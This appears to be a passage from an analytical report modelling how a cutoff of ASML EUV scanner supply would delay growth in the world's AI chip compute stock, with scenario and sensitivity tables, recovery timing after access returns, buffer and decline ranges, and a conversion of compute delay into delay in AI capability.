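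The erosion case ends 4.30 units short of the uninterrupted path. If output had merely stayed flat, it would have ended 3.73 short, so lost growth accounts for 87% of the shortfall and worn-out scanners for the other 13%. A two-year forecast that models wear in detail, down to the lifetime of a collector mirror, but omits the scanners that never arrived would miss most of the shortfall.

Lost growth matters this much because the industry would have made 5.73 units over the two years, and today's rate of output would supply only 2 of them. Even if every scanner stopped on the first day, about two thirds of the two-year shortfall would be growth that never happened. In the first year, however, today's rate would supply 1 of the 1.64 units expected, so a fab that keeps running avoids most of the early loss. This is why, after one year, a sudden loss causes a delay of 11 months and erosion causes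 a delay of only four.

### Changing the assumptions

The table below shows the delay in months after two years, changing one assumption at a time except in the row that combines two.

| Change | A, erosion | B, flat | C, sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Chip designs improve 1.35-fold a year | 11 | 8 | 21 |
| AI's share of wafers can rise from 60% to 100% | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Both of these | 7 | 3 | 19 |
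| Data centres retire chips after four years | 14 | 11 | 23 |
| Output would have grown only twofold a year | 12 | 9 | 22 |
| The loss affects half the world's AI chip output | 5 | 4 | 7 |

**Better designs.** Nvidia could keep improving its chip designs after ASML stopped deliveries. Dean's rate of 1.35-fold a year is probably too high for a cutoff, because much of it comes from moving to finer manufacturing processes, which requires new scanners. Dean expected chips to become 2.5 times as efficient for their size over three years, and attributed a factor of 1.7 to the move from TSMC's 4-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one. Without that move, the rate is about 1.14-fold a year, which would cut the erosion delay by only a month. But these figures are for raw 16-bit operations, and real AI workloads have sometimes gained far more from a new design.

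The most serious objection to the three cases is that fabs could move wafers from other chips to AI chips. AI output is growing 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the world's EUV capacity, partly because AI chips have taken a bigger share of the wafers. A cutoff would not stop that shift. If AI had 60% of the relevant wafers at the start, fabs could raise its output by up to two thirds without new scanners. In the flat case, AI output would then stay on its normal path for nearly seven months before levelling off.

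If designs also improved at Dean's full rate, lost growth and wear would each account for about half of the shortfall in the erosion case. So lost growth outweighs wear in the basic example, but that result depends on how many more wafers AI can take from phones. That number is falling fast at TSMC, and AI already takes nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The true delay is probably closer to the one in the top row than to the one in the row that combines both changes.

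With no buffer of parts, erosion causes a 15-month delay after two years, compared with 13 months for the six-month buffer and just under 12 for a one-year buffer. A perfect buffer that lasted the whole two years would keep output flat, with a delay of just over 10 months. A stockpile of parts is therefore worth having, but it can't remove most of the delay.

The speed of decline matters more when the decline is very fast. If fabs had no buffer and their light sources failed fast enough to halve output every month, the stock after two years would be 18% of the uninterrupted path, slightly worse than after the sudden loss of 90%. Total output during the decline would equal only about six weeks of normal production. The scanners would still decline gradually, but including that in a compute forecast would make almost no difference.

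Dean assumed that chips stay usable for roughly four years. Retirement barely affects a fast-growing stock of chips, because those more than four years old provide under 3% of its computing power. Retirement matters more once growth stops. With a four-year life, retirements would overtake new output after about 18 months in the sudden-loss case and 30 months in the erosion case, and the stock would begin to shrink.

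Owners would probably keep their chips longer than that in a shortage. Some investors, including Michael Burry, have argued that AI chips lose their value in three years or less because each new generation does far more work for its price. Patel replies that this holds only if buyers can get as many new chips as they want. When they can't, the rent on an old chip depends on how much money can be made by running the latest AI models on it. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that were already about two years old. A cutoff would make new chips much scarcer, so a long chip life is the safer assumption, although some chips would still break.

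Projections for a partial cutoff should split output into the part that is cut off and the part that isn't, project each separately, and add the two resulting stocks. If a cutoff affected half of the world's AI chip output, erosion would cause a five-month delay. If it affected only Taiwan, which makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, the delay would be 11 months, nearly as long as for a worldwide cutoff. It would be slightly shorter if fabs elsewhere received the scanners meant for Taiwan.

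If a government banned new scanners and upgrades but allowed repairs, the flat case would apply. Growth might continue for months if fabs were short of only one spare part and ASML's engineers were still working.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that compute growth has slowed further since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin. If normal growth were only twofold a year, the compute stock in the erosion case would after two years be 50% of its size without the interruption, instead of 37%. The delay would be almost the same, because less compute would be lost but each lost unit would take longer to make up.

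### When access returns

None of the three cases includes a recovery, but a blockade can end and a government can lift its controls. Setting output back to normal on the day either happens would be a mistake.

The fab would first need parts and engineers. ASML would face requests from every customer at once, many of them for the same collectors and droplet generators. The time to restart a fleet is roughly

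stopped scanners × weeks of work on each ÷ number of repair crews

As an invented example, if 180 scanners had stopped and each needed three weeks of work from one crew, 30 crews would take 18 weeks to service them all. Slow deliveries of parts could limit the pace more than the number of crews. Engineers would then have to requalify each scanner before it printed wafers for sale, and wafers started after that would take five to seven months to become working accelerators.

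In the erosion case, output would fall to 71% of its starting level after one year. If access returned then, output might stay at 71% for three months while repairs began, then climb back to 100% over the next six months. It might then start growing 2.5-fold a year again, 21 months after growth had stopped.

The delay in the stock of chips would keep rising long after the cutoff ended. It would be 11 months at the end of the second year, 16 at the end of the third and 20 at the end of the fifth, eventually approaching 21. Chips made during the cutoff would greatly reduce the delay at first, but they would hardly matter later because recent output makes up most of the stock in a fast-growing industry. The stock would therefore end up about as late as output.

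Growth could resume faster than that. If ASML had kept building scanners through the cutoff, it might have a year's worth in storage. But the engineers who install new scanners would also be needed to repair old ones, and repairs would usually raise output sooner than new installations. If ASML had instead stopped building, customers would face a wait that was already 15 to 27 months for most new orders in 2026. To make up lost time, output has to grow faster than it normally would. If stored scanners lifted output 10% above its delayed path and kept it there, the eventual delay would shrink by only five weeks.

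A fab loss would take far longer to reverse than a cutoff. If TSMC lost all of the roughly 176 EUV scanners it may own, ASML would need two years to replace them at its planned 2027 output, even if it supplied no other customer. The LessWrong post on Taiwan cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Because these estimates are so far apart, a modeller should use a wide range for the recovery time after a fab loss, not the recovery time used for a cutoff.

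### Ranges for the buffer and the decline

Nobody knows how long the buffer would last or how fast output would fall after it, so a projection should use ranges for both. Epoch AI does this for uncertain chip yields, prices and production lags. It gives each one a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A computer then repeatedly picks a random value from each distribution and calculates the result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses 10,000 such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

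A small table can serve much of the same purpose by showing the delay, in months, after two years for three buffers and three speeds of decline.

| Buffer | Output then halves every 3 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 months | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| 18 months | 11 | 11 | 10 |

If the speed of decline and the size of the buffer are independent, and each has a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of each outer value, the average delay is 13 months. That is almost the same as the delay with both middle values, but there is a 31% chance of a delay of 15 months or more. Delays that long occur only with a fast decline or no buffer. After one year, the delays in the nine combinations range from 3.5 to 8.5 months.

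The two ranges probably aren't independent. A fab with a large stock of parts is likely to have more capable engineers, so its output would hold up longer and then fall more slowly. Drawing the two values separately would make extreme outcomes look rarer than they are. A modeller can avoid this by drawing the type of owner first (TSMC, say, or a company with four scanners) and then a buffer and a decline rate that suit it.

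A remote shut-off of the scanners needs a separate scenario, because no buffer would help. Including it in the range of decline rates would produce an intermediate forecast that fits neither a gradual decline nor an abrupt stop.

The buffer must also exclude chips already counted as output. Epoch AI's component figures include a wafer from the moment the fab uses it, even if the chip made from it is still half built or in a warehouse. A forecaster who starts from those figures has already counted these chips and shouldn't add them again as a buffer.

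A projection should also show the normal path and the cutoff path separately, with the probability of each. Averaging them would turn a 5% chance of a 13-month delay into a delay of about three weeks, which would occur in neither outcome.

### Why a single step down gives the wrong dates

The easiest way to add a cutoff to an existing model is to lower chip output by some percentage from a given date. The erosion case makes 1.43 units of output over two years, so a modeller could replace it with a single drop to 72% of today's level, which produces the same total. The two versions agree after two years and at no other time:

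| Delay in months after | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 1 | 4 | 13 | 24 |
| One step down to 72% | 2 | 5 | 13 | 22 |
| One step down to 10% (sudden loss) | 5 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

The step makes the delay too long early on, when real fabs would still be using up their buffers, and too short later, because it holds output at 72% forever while real scanners would keep wearing out.

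Without a cutoff, the stock doubles in 9 months and triples in 14. In the single-step model, it doubles in 18 months and triples in about three years. With erosion, it doubles in 15 months but never triples, because all the remaining output would bring it to only 2.8 times its starting size.

Treating a cutoff as a fab loss, as in the last row, causes a much bigger error in the first year. Anyone using that projection to decide how urgently to respond would think AI had already lost 11 months when it had lost four.

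Models that work in whole years, like the table behind Dean's forecast, can't represent a six-month buffer. Monthly steps solve this, and the calculation still fits in a spreadsheet.

### From compute to AI capabilities

A delay in compute isn't necessarily an equal delay in what AI can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert one into the other. They use the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, judged by how long the task takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their rule is

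future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Their web app accepts any compute path, including one with a cutoff in it.

Under this rule, the time horizon depends only on the level of compute developers have reached, so a 13-month delay in compute delays capability by 13 months too. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. They don't consider this decisive because the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

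The rule probably overstates the delay from a cutoff. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that algorithmic progress slows as soon as growth in the compute for those experiments does. That is a fair approximation when compute growth changes gradually, but a cutoff changes it abruptly. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers whose compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year would still make algorithmic progress after it stopped growing. If research speeds up in proportion to compute, that progress would take 13 months to slow to half its former rate. In the erosion case, compute still grows by 85% in the first year.

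The rule also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that they no longer need much more hardware. If that happened during a cutoff, the compute delay would matter far less. The AI Futures Project's model allows for AI speeding up its own development, so it would be better for testing a cutoff late in the decade.

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's compute, while the three cases track the world's total compute. Dean expected the leading company's share of that total to grow about 1.5-fold a year. A rich AI company could keep outbidding other users for existing chips after new ones became scarce, so the best AI models might fall behind schedule by less than the world's total compute does. Smaller companies and universities would fall further behind.
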